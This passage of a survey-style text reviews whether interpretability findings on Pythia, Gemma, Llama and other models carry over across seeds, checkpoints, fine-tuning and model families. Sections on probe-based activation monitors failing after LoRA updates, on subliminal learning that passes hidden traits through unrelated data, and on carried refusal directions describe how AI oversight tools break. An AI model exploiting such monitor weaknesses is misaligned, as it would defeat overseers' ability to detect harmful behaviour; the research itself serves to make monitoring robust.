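| An SAE reconstructs the activations | Fails in most layers without a map, works with one | Reuse through a map |
| An SAE feature responds to certain tokens | Holds for some features, up to about half in the best layer | Reuse through a map |

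Because of these exceptions, the number of seeds matters. Suppose one run in ten learns a different circuit. A researcher who trains three seeds has a 73% chance of seeing no exception, and with five seeds the chance is still 59%. A 95% chance of finding at least one requires 29 seeds, and few researchers can train that many copies of a large model. A result that holds in three to five seeds is therefore good evidence of what the recipe usually produces, but weak evidence that it always does so. For a particular model that matters, such as one a company is about to release, checking the mechanism in that model directly is safer.

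## Do findings hold at other checkpoints and sizes of the same recipe?

Two checkpoints of one training run are more closely related than two seeds, so a probe trained on one may work unchanged on the other. Two sizes of one recipe are less closely related, and a tool built for one size needs at least a map between the models to work on the other. Both comparisons matter because developers keep training models that researchers have already studied, and researchers study small models to learn about large ones.

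### One kind of head at four sizes

Trott studied *1-back heads*, his name for heads that attend to the preceding token. He took nine seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), 36 models in all, and ran them on ten English stories of about 1,000 words each. For each head $h$ and each sentence of $n$ tokens, he calculated the average attention to the preceding token:

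$$R_h=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n}A_h(i,\,i-1)$$

Here $A_h(i,j)$ is the share of attention that head $h$ gives to token $j$ when it processes token $i$. The sum starts at 2 because the first token has no predecessor. If a head gives the preceding token 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8 of its attention in a five-token sentence, $R_h$ is 0.8. For each model and checkpoint, Trott took the highest $R_h$ of any head.

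This maximum began to climb at around step 1,000, or roughly 2 billion tokens, in seeds of every size. A single smooth function of the training step explained 95% of the variance across all the models and checkpoints. Trajectories correlated at 0.99 on average between two seeds of the same size, and at 0.95 on average between two models of different sizes.

Larger models started slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak. Some of this may be because they have more heads. Pythia-14M has 24 heads and Pythia-410M has 384, and the highest of 384 scores will tend to exceed the highest of 24 even if the heads are no better on average. A fairer comparison would take the best of 24 heads drawn at random from the larger model.

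The heads' positions were less consistent across models. The strongest 1-back heads in Pythia-14M were in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed, and across sizes the middle layers tended only loosely to score highest. When Trott changed the score to attention to the preceding token divided by attention to the current one, his findings about timing stayed the same, but those about position did not. The differences in position may therefore come partly from the measurement.

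Trott studied only attention patterns and did not remove any heads, so his results do not show that the models use the information these heads gather. Attending to the preceding token is also about the simplest thing a head can do, and more complex mechanisms may well develop on a less regular schedule.

### What a correlation of 0.95 allows

These correlations are weaker evidence of shared timing than they look, because any two scores that start low and end high will correlate, even if they rise at different times. Trott lists 15 different checkpoints (he counts 16). Twelve come from the first 1,000 steps and the others from steps 50,000, 100,000 and 143,000. If one mechanism's score jumped from 0 to 1 at step 2,000 and another's did so at step 40,000, both scores would be 0 at the first twelve checkpoints and 1 at the last three, and their correlation would be exactly 1.

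If one model has reached half its final score by step 1,000 and another's score has not started to rise, their correlation on these checkpoints is still 0.95, the same as Trott's average for models of different sizes. Even the logarithm of the step number, which contains no information about attention, has a correlation of 0.86 with the imaginary curve. His fitted curve explains 95% of the variance, but this figure has the same weakness, since most of that variance is the difference between scores before and after the rise.

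The 1-back heads probably form at similar times in different models. Rivière and Trott tracked modifier heads, some of which may be 1-back heads, at many more checkpoints and found that they also kept a common schedule across seeds. But correlation between trajectories is a poor measure of agreement between models. A better test would compare onset steps directly, using closely spaced checkpoints, and include a second kind of head as a control. If the 1-back trajectories of two models correlate no better with each other than with the trajectory of induction heads, they have only growth during training in common.

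### The same algorithm with different heads

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed whole circuits through Pythia's training, using four tasks that small models can learn.

| Task | Example prompt | Correct continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary |
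| Gendered pronouns | So Paul is such a good cook, isn't | he |
| Greater-than | The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17 | Any number above 32 |
| Subject-verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet | are |

They tested behaviour in models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and extracted circuits from those with up to 2.8 billion. Each circuit was the smallest they could find that kept at least 80% of the model's performance on the task.

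Most sizes learned each task after a similar number of tokens, and the heads involved appeared at about the same time. Induction heads formed soon after 2 billion tokens. *Name-mover heads*, which copy the right name in the IOI task, formed between 2 and 8 billion tokens. The two largest models learned IOI at about the same pace as Pythia-160M, so larger models did not always learn faster.

Individual heads kept changing roles after a circuit had formed. In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion, a tenth of the way through training. If it had been labelled a name mover at step 10,000, the label would have been wrong for most of the remaining run. The model's main *successor head*, a type of head that raises the score of the next item in a series (such as "Friday" after "Thursday"), lost that role near the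 end of training, just as a head in layer 11 gained it. The model's performance on the tasks stayed about the same throughout these changes.

Tigges and colleagues then asked whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads. In IOI, some heads detect that "John" has already appeared. Others, called S-inhibition heads, use this to steer the name movers away from "John". Finally, the name movers copy "Mary", while copy-suppression heads lower the score of the repeated name. For each of these three steps, the researchers calculated

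$$\frac{\text{effect of disabling the expected heads}}{\text{effect of disabling every head that could contribute to the step}}$$

The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step. They stayed fairly steady across checkpoints, including those where heads swapped roles, in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The match between sizes was imperfect, since larger models used heads that detect duplicate tokens and Pythia-160M did not.

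This is good evidence that a description of the IOI circuit can still hold when different heads carry it out. The researchers selected the heads afresh at every checkpoint, by function and importance, so the result is a form of rediscovery. It is weaker evidence that the algorithm never changed, because they tested for only one algorithm and a score of 50% leaves room for others to contribute. They also checked stability in this detail for only one of the four tasks, and they warn that harder tasks, which may have several good solutions, could behave differently.

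The size and membership of the circuits fluctuated, sometimes sharply, and the gendered-pronoun circuit changed considerably even late in training. Larger models had larger and more stable circuits. The correlation between model size and circuit size ranged from 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task, but with at most six model sizes, only the 0.9 is clearly distinguishable from chance. Some of the fluctuation is probably noise of the kind that Bayat Makou and colleagues found when they repeated a circuit search on a single model.

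Later work supports the claim about timing. The models that Tigges and colleagues used were all trained on the same text in the same order, which might have made their timing similar. The seeds in Trott's two studies were trained on that text in different orders, and the heads he studied still appeared at the expected point in training. Later work gives less support to the claim that little changes after a circuit has formed, because researchers who study features instead of heads keep finding changes.

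### Following features through training

A separate sparse autoencoder for each checkpoint makes features hard to track, because even two dictionaries for the same model disagree. A *crosscoder* avoids this by learning one dictionary for several checkpoints at once. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. If $a^\theta(x)$ is the activation at checkpoint $\theta$ for input $x$, the crosscoder computes

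$$f(x)=\sigma\Bigl(\sum_{\theta}W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\theta}\,a^{\theta}(x)+b_{\mathrm{enc}}\Bigr),\qquad \hat a^{\theta}(x)=W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\theta}\,f(x)+b_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\theta}$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that sets most entries to zero. Each feature has a single activation per input, but a separate decoder vector for each checkpoint. The length of that vector shows how strongly the feature is present there, and its direction shows where the model writes it.

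Some features existed from the random initialisation and slowly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, and most of these lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. Only 21 of the 32 checkpoints come from step 1,000 or later, so a feature that appears then must survive almost to the end to pass 60%. A feature's direction before step 1,000 was nearly orthogonal to its direction afterwards. From then on, the direction turned gradually and remained similar through the end of training.

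Simpler features tended to come first, though the correlation between a feature's complexity and the time of its peak was only 0.31. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) describes a similar order in Pythia-410M, with features for particular tokens appearing before features for concepts. In Pythia-6.9B, features that record the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Induction heads form much earlier, so the time at which induction seems to develop depends on whether one looks at heads or at the features of one middle layer.

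Ge and colleagues also saw features replace one another within a task. For sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", the main contributor shifted among three features that mark the phrase between subject and verb. This resembles the role-swapping between heads in Pythia-160M, and the task is one that Tigges and colleagues had also used.

A crosscoder is biased towards finding persistence, because each feature has to respond to the same inputs at every checkpoint where it is present. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) trained separate autoencoders at seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, and matched features by how similarly they fired. Far fewer features lasted than in the crosscoder results. Of the features active at step 1,000 in Pythia-160M, 43% of the quarter with the most varied firing patterns survived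 to the end, compared with 0.6% of the quarter with the least varied. This method is biased against finding persistence, because some features will fail to match only because the autoencoders differ. The true survival rate probably lies between the two results.

Stecher and colleagues matched 51 features of Pythia-160M across most of training. By step 1,000, these features already fired on much the same tokens as at the end of training, but their directions were close to random relative to their final ones. The finding about firing is partly circular, because the researchers had selected the features for stable firing, but that selection does not explain the change in direction. Replacing the final directions with those from step 1,000 raised the loss by 0.96 nats, about as much as removing the features altogether (0.90). A steering vector from step 1,000 would therefore probably be useless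 at the end of training, even if the model had represented the concept all along.

Lasting features are not necessarily interesting. Of the 51, 32 had reasonably clear meanings, such as words that introduce a contrast, but removing all 32 together had almost no effect on the loss. Nearly all of the effect came from the other 19, many of which respond to encoding errors and fragments of characters.

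### Flat accuracy can hide change

A mechanism may keep changing after the model's accuracy has levelled off. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) tested this in *Crosscoding Through Time*, using crosscoders on three models of about a billion parameters, including Pythia-1B. On a test of subject-verb agreement, Pythia-1B's accuracy rose from near chance after 128 million tokens to above 90% after 4 billion, then stayed level until the end of training.

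They estimated how much each feature $i$ contributed to the correct answer at each checkpoint $c$, an *indirect effect* $\mathrm{IE}_i^c$, and compared the checkpoints by

$$\frac{|\mathrm{IE}_i^{c}|}{\sum_{c'}|\mathrm{IE}_i^{c'}|}$$

A feature for the word fragment "-ans" became less important over training, with shares of 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15 at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. The share for a preposition feature rose from 0.00 to 0.01 and then 0.99. The second and third checkpoints had similar accuracy and, as expected, shared many important features, but other features mattered at only one of them. In OLMo-1B, accuracy mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but the activations in its middle layer kept changing up to 3 trillion.

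Bayazit and colleagues note that their results depend on which checkpoints they chose, that labelling features is partly subjective, and that their effect estimates are approximate. Still, unchanged accuracy is not enough to show that a model is using the same features. The features could change while the IOI algorithm stays stable, because the same types of head could carry out the same steps on different features.

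### Phases without fixed dates

The step at which Pythia's heads form may be specific to Pythia. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared the predictions of 1,418 model instances with three simple quantities: how common a word is, how likely it is given the four words before it, and how close its meaning is to the context. Every model went through the same three phases. At first, its predictions increasingly followed word frequency. Then the weight on frequency fell as the weight on the preceding words rose. Finally, both levelled off.

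The models went through the phases in the same order but at different points in training. Models trained on OpenWebText, a different collection of text, generally entered the phases in fewer steps than Pythia, although each of their steps contained only a quarter as many tokens. The 18 models that Michaelov and colleagues trained ran for only 4,000 steps, or about 2.1 billion tokens, so they went through the phases on roughly as much text as Pythia processes before its 1-back heads appear. The token threshold that *Mechanistic Data Attribution* proposed for induction heads may hold within one recipe, but these results suggest that it differs between recipes.

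The effect of size also differed between Pythia and GPT-2. Larger Pythia models usually entered the phases earlier, as Trott found for the onset of 1-back heads, but the larger of two GPT-2 sizes entered them later. The results on phases concern outputs, so they do not show that mechanisms form in the same order in these models.

### When to check again

Checkpoints from before and after the main transition are best treated as different models. In Pythia, this transition falls between about steps 1,000 and 2,500. Directions found on one side of it are unlikely to work on the other, and features may disappear. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) reports that, in tasks such as addition, many features that models learned before a sudden improvement were gone after it. For another recipe, researchers should use the loss and the activations to find the transition, not the token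 count.

After the transition, a claim that the model has a certain type of head, or solves a simple task by a certain series of steps, will probably hold for the rest of the run. A claim about which particular head performs a function, or which features are most important, may not. Directions drift slowly, so a probe or steering vector may work unchanged at a nearby checkpoint, but researchers should test it before using it much later in training.

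Three events justify a new search. The first is a jump in the loss or in accuracy on the task. The second is a fall in the similarity of middle-layer activations between successive checkpoints, which can reveal changes that accuracy misses. Bayazit and colleagues used this similarity together with accuracy to choose their checkpoints. The third is a fall in the labelled head's own score, such as $R_h$ for a 1-back head. This score takes little compute, so it can be calculated at every checkpoint, and it would have shown that the name mover stopped at 30 billion tokens. No stage of training can be assumed stable, since Stecher and colleagues found that the last layer of Pythia-160M reorganised at around step 120,000, with more than four-fifths of training complete. Fine-tuning after pretraining is another reason to check.

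Researchers studying another size of the same recipe can reuse the list of head types to look for, the order in which they form, and roughly when in training they form. They will probably have to search again for the layer where each type occurs, and will probably find a circuit with a few parts added or missing.

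## Do findings survive fine-tuning and other updates?

Developers usually modify a released model, by storing its parameters at lower precision to make it cheaper to run, or by training it further to turn it into a chatbot or adapt it to a customer's needs. The updated version keeps the original's coordinate system, so researchers can reasonably try reusing a probe, a dictionary or even a list of head numbers as is.

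However, the coordinates may not stay the same during the update. If an update changes the activation for a prompt $x$ from $h(x)$ to $h'(x)$, the score from a linear probe $w$ changes by

$$w^\top\bigl(h'(x)-h(x)\bigr)$$

If this change is the same for every prompt, the probe still ranks the prompts in the same order. The ranking gets worse if the change differs between prompts enough to mix the two classes. Even a small change in the activations can do this if it lies along $w$. Changes perpendicular to $w$ don't affect the ranking, whatever their size.

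### Probes after twelve updates

Some developers use probes as monitors, for instance to flag harmful requests. They train the probe once and may later update the model it monitors. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested whether such probes keep working after an update, using two chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

Duan trained probes for four properties of a prompt: whether it is harmful, whether it contains personal data, whether it describes a high-stakes situation, and whether it is truly unsafe or only looks unsafe (Duan's "refusal-compliance" probe). Each probe reads the residual stream at the prompt's last token, in one of six layers. Duan trained five probes on different subsamples of the data for every combination of model, property and layer, then froze them.

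The twelve updates include five methods of quantisation, which stores numbers with fewer bits. The other seven use *LoRA*, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that keeps each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains a small correction, called an adapter, so that $W'=W+BA$. The matrices $B$ and $A$ are thin, so their product has a low rank, here 16. Duan trained one adapter for following instructions, one for safe refusals and one for removing personal data, and tested each both as a separate add-on and merged into $W$. For the last update, QLoRA, Duan trained a safety adapter on top of a model already quantised to 4 bits.

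Duan measured each probe by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Before the full experiment, Duan defined a *big drop* as a fall in AUC of at least 0.05 and an *operational failure* as an AUC below 0.70 after the update. Duan counted only probes with an AUC of at least 0.75 on the original model, and every probe met this threshold.

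| Update | Tests | Median change in AUC | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation to 8 or 4 bits | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights only (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

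The gap between quantisation and fine-tuning is too large to be noise, and it appears in both models. Duan suggests it reflects what each update is meant to preserve. Quantisation methods, unlike fine-tuning, are designed to keep the model's outputs the same, which seems to keep the activations nearly the same too.

The exact percentages for fine-tuning are less certain than 1,680 tests would suggest, because the tests cover only four different adapters per model. A merged adapter is the same adapter in another form, and 98% of the big drops in either LoRA condition occurred in both. As a check, Duan trained the safety adapter from three seeds, and the median changes in AUC differed by at most 0.024. The higher figure for QLoRA may partly reflect the adapter's purpose, since Duan used QLoRA only for a safety adapter, whereas the LoRA figures average over three kinds of adapter.

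An update that raised every prompt's score equally would leave AUC unchanged, but a monitor with a fixed threshold might flag everything. Developers who quantise a model should therefore recheck the threshold even if the probe ranks prompts as well as before.

### Which probes go stale

The personal-data probes were the most fragile, with big drops in 57% of all tests, compared with 36% for harmfulness, 21% for high stakes and 8% for refusal-compliance. These percentages include tests after quantisation, which caused only 16 of the 768 big drops. After fine-tuning alone, at least 82% of personal-data tests showed a big drop, compared with at most 12% of refusal-compliance tests.

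One explanation is that two of the seven fine-tuning conditions trained the models to handle personal data differently. But the refusal-compliance probes barely changed, even though three of the seven conditions trained refusals. Duan also suggests that a narrow property such as the presence of a phone number may lie in low-variance directions, which fine-tuning can easily disturb. The personal-data probes were also the weakest before fine-tuning, with a median AUC of 0.85, so a smaller drop was enough to count them as failures.

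*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) also reports that standard probes lose more accuracy after updates than probes that use distances to a fixed set of examples.

### Drift and erasure

A stale probe could mean *drift*, where the updated model still represents the property but in a different direction, or *erasure*, where the information is gone. In the earlier example of nouns and verbs in two dimensions, rotating the activations is drift, and setting the noun coordinate to zero is erasure.

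To distinguish drift from lost information, Duan trained new probes on the updated models' activations. If the information were gone, a new probe would fail as well. In 42 cases, the new probes regained a median of 98% of the lost AUC, so most of the staleness was due to drift.

This may not hold for every monitor. All four properties are properties of the prompt, and a fine-tuned model will probably still represent a phone number it has just read. Fine-tuning could more plausibly erase a property of the model's own processing, such as an intention to mislead the user. In addition, a new probe's success shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

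### Predicting and repairing staleness

Rechecking every probe after every update requires running the updated model on labelled examples. Duan therefore tried to predict the change in AUC from what developers know beforehand, such as the type of update, the layer, the probe's original AUC and the distance between the two classes' average activations. Duan compared these predictions with simple lookup tables of average changes in similar cases, using the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes, where 1 would be a perfect ranking.

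| Left out of the predictor's training data | Best lookup table | Best learned predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| One family of updates | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| One monitored property | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| One model | 0.64 | 0.67 |

Duan counts "LoRA" and "merged LoRA" as separate families, so when one was left out, the predictor could still learn from the same adapters in the other form. This makes the result for unseen families, which looks the most impressive, less convincing. The small advantage on an unseen model matters more to a developer whose model is neither Gemma nor Qwen, but Duan could not test this well with only two models. The predictions are good enough to decide which probes to check first, which is how Duan recommends using them.

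Because the information usually survives, a stale probe can be reused through a map. Duan ran the original and updated models on the same unlabelled prompts, fitted a map $A$ from the new activations to the old ones, and applied the frozen probe to $A\,h'(x)$ instead of $h'(x)$. This requires no new labels, but the developer must have kept either the original model or its activations.

Duan tried this on 216 combinations of model, property, update and layer. The probe needed no repair in 105 of them, and the map repaired it in the other 111. A probe counted as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUC or ended above 0.70, which is lenient, since a probe that started at 0.95 could pass at 0.71. The actual scores were much better. With the best map, the personal-data probes returned to between 0.853 and 0.861 (originally 0.855), and the harmfulness probes to between 0.954 and 0.958 (originally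 0.951). Random rotations and maps fitted to mismatched prompts made the probes worse, so the improvement depends on matching the two models' activations correctly.

### Dictionaries from base to chat models

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) take far more compute to train than probes, so reusing them saves more. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, tested whether SAEs can be reused between base models, which have only learned to predict text, and the chat models fine-tuned from them. They replaced a middle layer's activations with an SAE's reconstruction and measured how well the model still predicted text. In the chat version of Mistral-7B, the base model's SAE did nearly as well as one trained on the chat model itself, though it used more features per token. Results were similar for a small Qwen model.

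SAEs failed to transfer in two situations. First, fewer than 1% of tokens, mostly the marker that opens a text and some line breaks, have unusually large activations, which the SAEs reconstructed very badly. Training the Mistral SAE on another 5 million tokens, after the original 800 million, fixed this. Second, SAEs did not transfer between the two versions of the first Gemma 2B, whose weights differed more than usual.

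*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths. Switching the base model's input from ordinary text to conversations increased the unexplained variance by about 5%. Then switching to the chat model added only 2% to 3%. Most of the loss therefore came from using the SAE on unfamiliar text, and would have happened without fine-tuning.

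But McCann's SAEs reconstructed even random noise well, so good reconstruction does not show that the features mean the same thing. Galichin and colleagues looked at the tokens whose activations differed most between the two models (a cosine similarity below 0.9), which made up 13% to 17% of tokens depending on depth. For these tokens, the overlap between the sets of active features was between 0.1 and 0.5. Each SAE uses 100 features per token, so about 18 to 67 were active in both models.

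They call this *feature drift*. Duan uses "drift" to mean that the direction for a property moves, whereas here the dictionary's directions stay fixed but the model uses them in different contexts. The low overlap partly results from how they chose the tokens, and they give no baseline for how much overlap would remain after a small random disturbance. Still, the low overlap is a good reason to check a feature's label on the chat model, even when the SAE reconstructs the activations well. A feature that fires on recipes in the base model may also fire on something else after fine-tuning.

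### Separating shared features from new ones

A reused dictionary can't contain a feature that only the fine-tuned model has. A crosscoder, which Ge and colleagues used to follow features through training, can contain one if trained on both models at once. If a feature's decoder vector for the base model has shrunk to zero, fine-tuning appears to have created that feature.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that most of these "chat-only" features in an ordinary crosscoder are artefacts. They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B at layer 13. The usual training penalty for feature $j$ is

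$$f_j(x)\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\right)$$

where $f_j(x)$ is the feature's activation and the two $d_j$ are its decoder vectors. If the base model uses a feature only weakly, setting its base vector to zero may save more in penalty than it costs in accuracy. The crosscoder can also split a shared feature into a base-only and a chat-only copy. One copy costs $f_j\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert$ and the other $f_j\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert$, which adds up to the same penalty as before.

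To find such cases, Minder and colleagues measured how well each chat-only feature could help to reconstruct the *base* model's activations. They fitted the best multiple of the feature for each model,

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}}=\arg\min_\beta\sum_i\bigl\lVert\beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}-h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\bigr\rVert^2$$

and the same for the chat model, then took the ratio $\beta_j^{\text{base}}/\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$. This is near 0 for a feature specific to the chat model and near 1 for one that both models use equally. By stricter versions of this test, most of the 3,176 chat-only features were not specific to the chat model.

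They then trained a crosscoder with *BatchTopK*, which keeps a fixed number of features active per batch and does not penalise the vectors' lengths. Splitting a feature now counts as two active features instead of one. Most of the chat-only features in this crosscoder passed the test, and many had clear meanings, such as false statements by the user or questions about the model's own feelings. About 40% of them fired mainly on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's replies.

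These features also affected behaviour. Minder and colleagues added them to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and compared the output with the real chat model's. They did not need to map between the two models' activations, because the chat model was fine-tuned from the base model. Near the start of a reply, the half of the features that looked most specific to the chat model closed 50% of the gap between the outputs, and the other half closed 6%. The whole dictionary closed 78% of the gap near the start of a reply but only 59% over full replies, so it misses much of what fine-tuning changed.

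Minder and colleagues acknowledge that crosscoders can't show whether a chat-only feature is entirely new or an old one that now fires in different contexts. If the feature drift Galichin and colleagues describe is common, some chat-only features may be old ones.

### A circuit that fine-tuning extends

Researchers can also test a base model's circuit in a fine-tuned version by using the attention heads with the same numbers. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) did this in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* for a circuit that tracks objects. They told Llama-7B which object was in each of seven boxes, then asked what one box contained. A circuit of 72 heads did as well as the whole model. Some heads find the position of the right object, others pass that position to the end of the prompt, and a final group attends to that position and copies the object.

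They then kept the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions and replaced the output of every other head with its average.

| Model | Further training | Accuracy of the whole model | Accuracy with the original 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

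Random sets of heads of the same size scored 1% or less, so the old circuit clearly still works. In Goat and FLoat it reproduces 89% and 88% of the whole model's accuracy, but the old heads would have reached 80% (66 divided by 82) even if they had not improved. Of the 16 points that arithmetic training added, the old heads account for 7 in Goat and 6 in FLoat. A fresh search in each of these models found about 175 heads, including most of the original ones, so the account of the base model's circuit was still correct but no longer complete.

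Heads in the larger circuits had the same functions as before. When Prakash and colleagues copied the outputs of the final group of heads from a fine-tuned model into Llama-7B, its accuracy rose to the fine-tuned model's level. They take this as evidence that fine-tuning improved how those heads fetch the object. But those heads' outputs already contain the answer, so copying them would raise accuracy wherever in the model the improvement arose. The experiment is better evidence that the two models still share coordinates, since Llama-7B could use the copied outputs without any conversion.

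This evidence comes from one task, and none of the versions was trained on it directly. A circuit for a behaviour that fine-tuning deliberately changes could survive less well. Prakash and colleagues did not repeat the search on the same model, so some of the additional heads may be due to noise in the method.

### Subliminal learning

Shared lineage also affects what one model can learn from another. Cloud and colleagues discovered *subliminal learning*, in which a "teacher" model with a preference for owls generates sequences of numbers, and a "student" trained on them acquires the preference, although the sequences contain no reference to owls. This happened when both models came from the same base model, but not when their initial parameters differed. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain this by showing that the student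 learns a direction close to the teacher's steering vector, whose effect on the numbers is partly specific to that model. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student improved at counting letters after training on unrelated answers from a teacher with the same base model, while a student with another base model did not. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find some transfer between Pythia models with different initial weights and data order, but it was much weaker. Among students that exceeded every control, the median increase in the probability of naming the teacher's preferred animal was 0.8 percentage points, compared with 35.3 when teacher and student shared a base model. They had to retrain two models for these tests because the released PolyPythias that were supposed to vary only the initial weights did not actually do so. These results show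 that models of one lineage respond unusually similarly to the same training data, but not that a probe or circuit found in one will work in another. The student acquires the trait through further training, whereas a reused probe has to work on the model as it is.

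## Do findings carry over to other model families?

Families such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma come from different developers and usually differ in training data, vocabulary, width and depth. They share no trained parameters, so there is no reason to expect a probe trained on one to work unchanged on another. Bakker and Louizos tried this with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same width and depth, and the probes did no better than chance. Most researchers therefore fit a map between two models' activations. Their results range from complete success to mapped directions that are hard to distinguish from random ones.

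### Do capable models converge?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. As Bakker and Louizos summarise it, models converge on a common geometry as they become more capable, so examples related by the same concepts have similar patterns of similarity in different models. If this is true, findings should apply to a wider range of models as models improve, and studying one good model should teach researchers something about the next, whoever builds it. But the hypothesis concerns the distances between inputs in a model's representations, so it does not imply that two models share coordinates or circuits, or that they use what they share in the same way.

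Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, measured the agreement between 17 chat models. At middle depth, the average CKA was 0.84, compared with 0.01 when they mismatched the prompts. Agreement was weaker for local structure, with fewer than four of each prompt's ten nearest neighbours in one model also among its ten nearest in the other. Agreement was also higher within a family than across families. The correlation between two models' tables of distances was 0.71 within a family and 0.53 across families.

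These figures show that current models are similar, but to test whether models are converging, researchers would have to show that agreement grows with capability. It is also unclear what the shared geometry does. According to Armstrong and colleagues, Usama and Chang found in 2026 that information shared across models can have little causal influence on their predictions, even though a probe can decode it from each. Convergence of that kind would help more with monitoring a model than with changing it.

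### Carrying a tool through a map

Armstrong and colleagues then tested whether tools built on one model work on another. They used 11 instruction-tuned models of 1 to 72 billion parameters from five families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and Mistral). For each of the 110 ordered pairs of source and target, they ran both models on the same unlabelled prompts and recorded the residual stream at the last token, halfway or three-quarters of the way through the network. They scaled each activation to unit length and fitted a linear map between the two models' activations by ridge regression, which penalises large weights.

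They used these maps to transfer three tools. The *refusal direction* is the average activation for 128 harmful instructions minus the average for 128 harmless ones, and adding it to a model's activations should make the model refuse harmless requests. The *correctness direction* is the average difference in activations between correct and incorrect answers to 50 labelled questions. They used it to choose answers in two multiple-choice tests, ARC-Challenge (school science) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). The third tool is a probe that separates positive from negative reviews.

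For steering and correctness, they measured recovery relative to a baseline:

$$R=\frac{E_{\text{carried}}-E_0}{E_{\text{native}}-E_0}$$

Here $E_{\text{carried}}$ is the result with the carried tool, $E_{\text{native}}$ the result with the target's own tool, and $E_0$ the result with neither. For example, Qwen2.5-7B answers 52% of the ARC questions correctly without a direction and 78% with its own correctness direction. If using a carried direction amounted to guessing at random among four answers, accuracy would be 25% and recovery about −104%. A recovery slightly above zero on ARC is therefore much better than chance.

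| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal steering | ARC | TruthfulQA | Accuracy of sentiment probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,400 ordinary questions from nine domains | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| The same, plus prompts of the kind the tool reads | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| The same, plus similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| 600 mathematics problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
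| Ordinary questions, with a random source direction | 0% | −149% | −3% | 47.5% |

The targets' own sentiment probes averaged 89.5%. For refusal, the added prompts were 256 harmful and 256 harmless instructions, but 16 of each worked as well on average. The 102% recovery comes from a single steering strength per target, and its interval runs from 99% to 106% (calculated by resampling models, because pairs share them). Over the full range of strengths, recovery was 95%. The 102% therefore does not mean that carried directions are better than native ones.

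With the extra prompts, refusal steering recovered 102% both within and across families. The direction from Llama-3.2-1B recovered 101% on Llama-3.1-70B. With ordinary questions alone, average recovery depended more on the target model, ranging from 12% in Qwen2.5-7B to 81% in Gemma-2-2B.

### Coverage

The prompts used to fit the map have to resemble the tool's inputs, and matching the topic may not be enough. The map fitted on ordinary questions recovered only 16% of the improvement on ARC, even though 600 of those questions came from ARC. The correctness direction is applied to a question followed by a candidate answer, but the map had been fitted only on questions.

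Armstrong and colleagues turn this into a *coverage score*, which needs no labels from the target. Let $X_c$ hold the source model's activations for the prompts used to fit the map, centred and with one prompt per row. Let $\delta_S$ be the tool, written as a difference between two average activations, and $\lambda$ the strength of the ridge penalty. The score is

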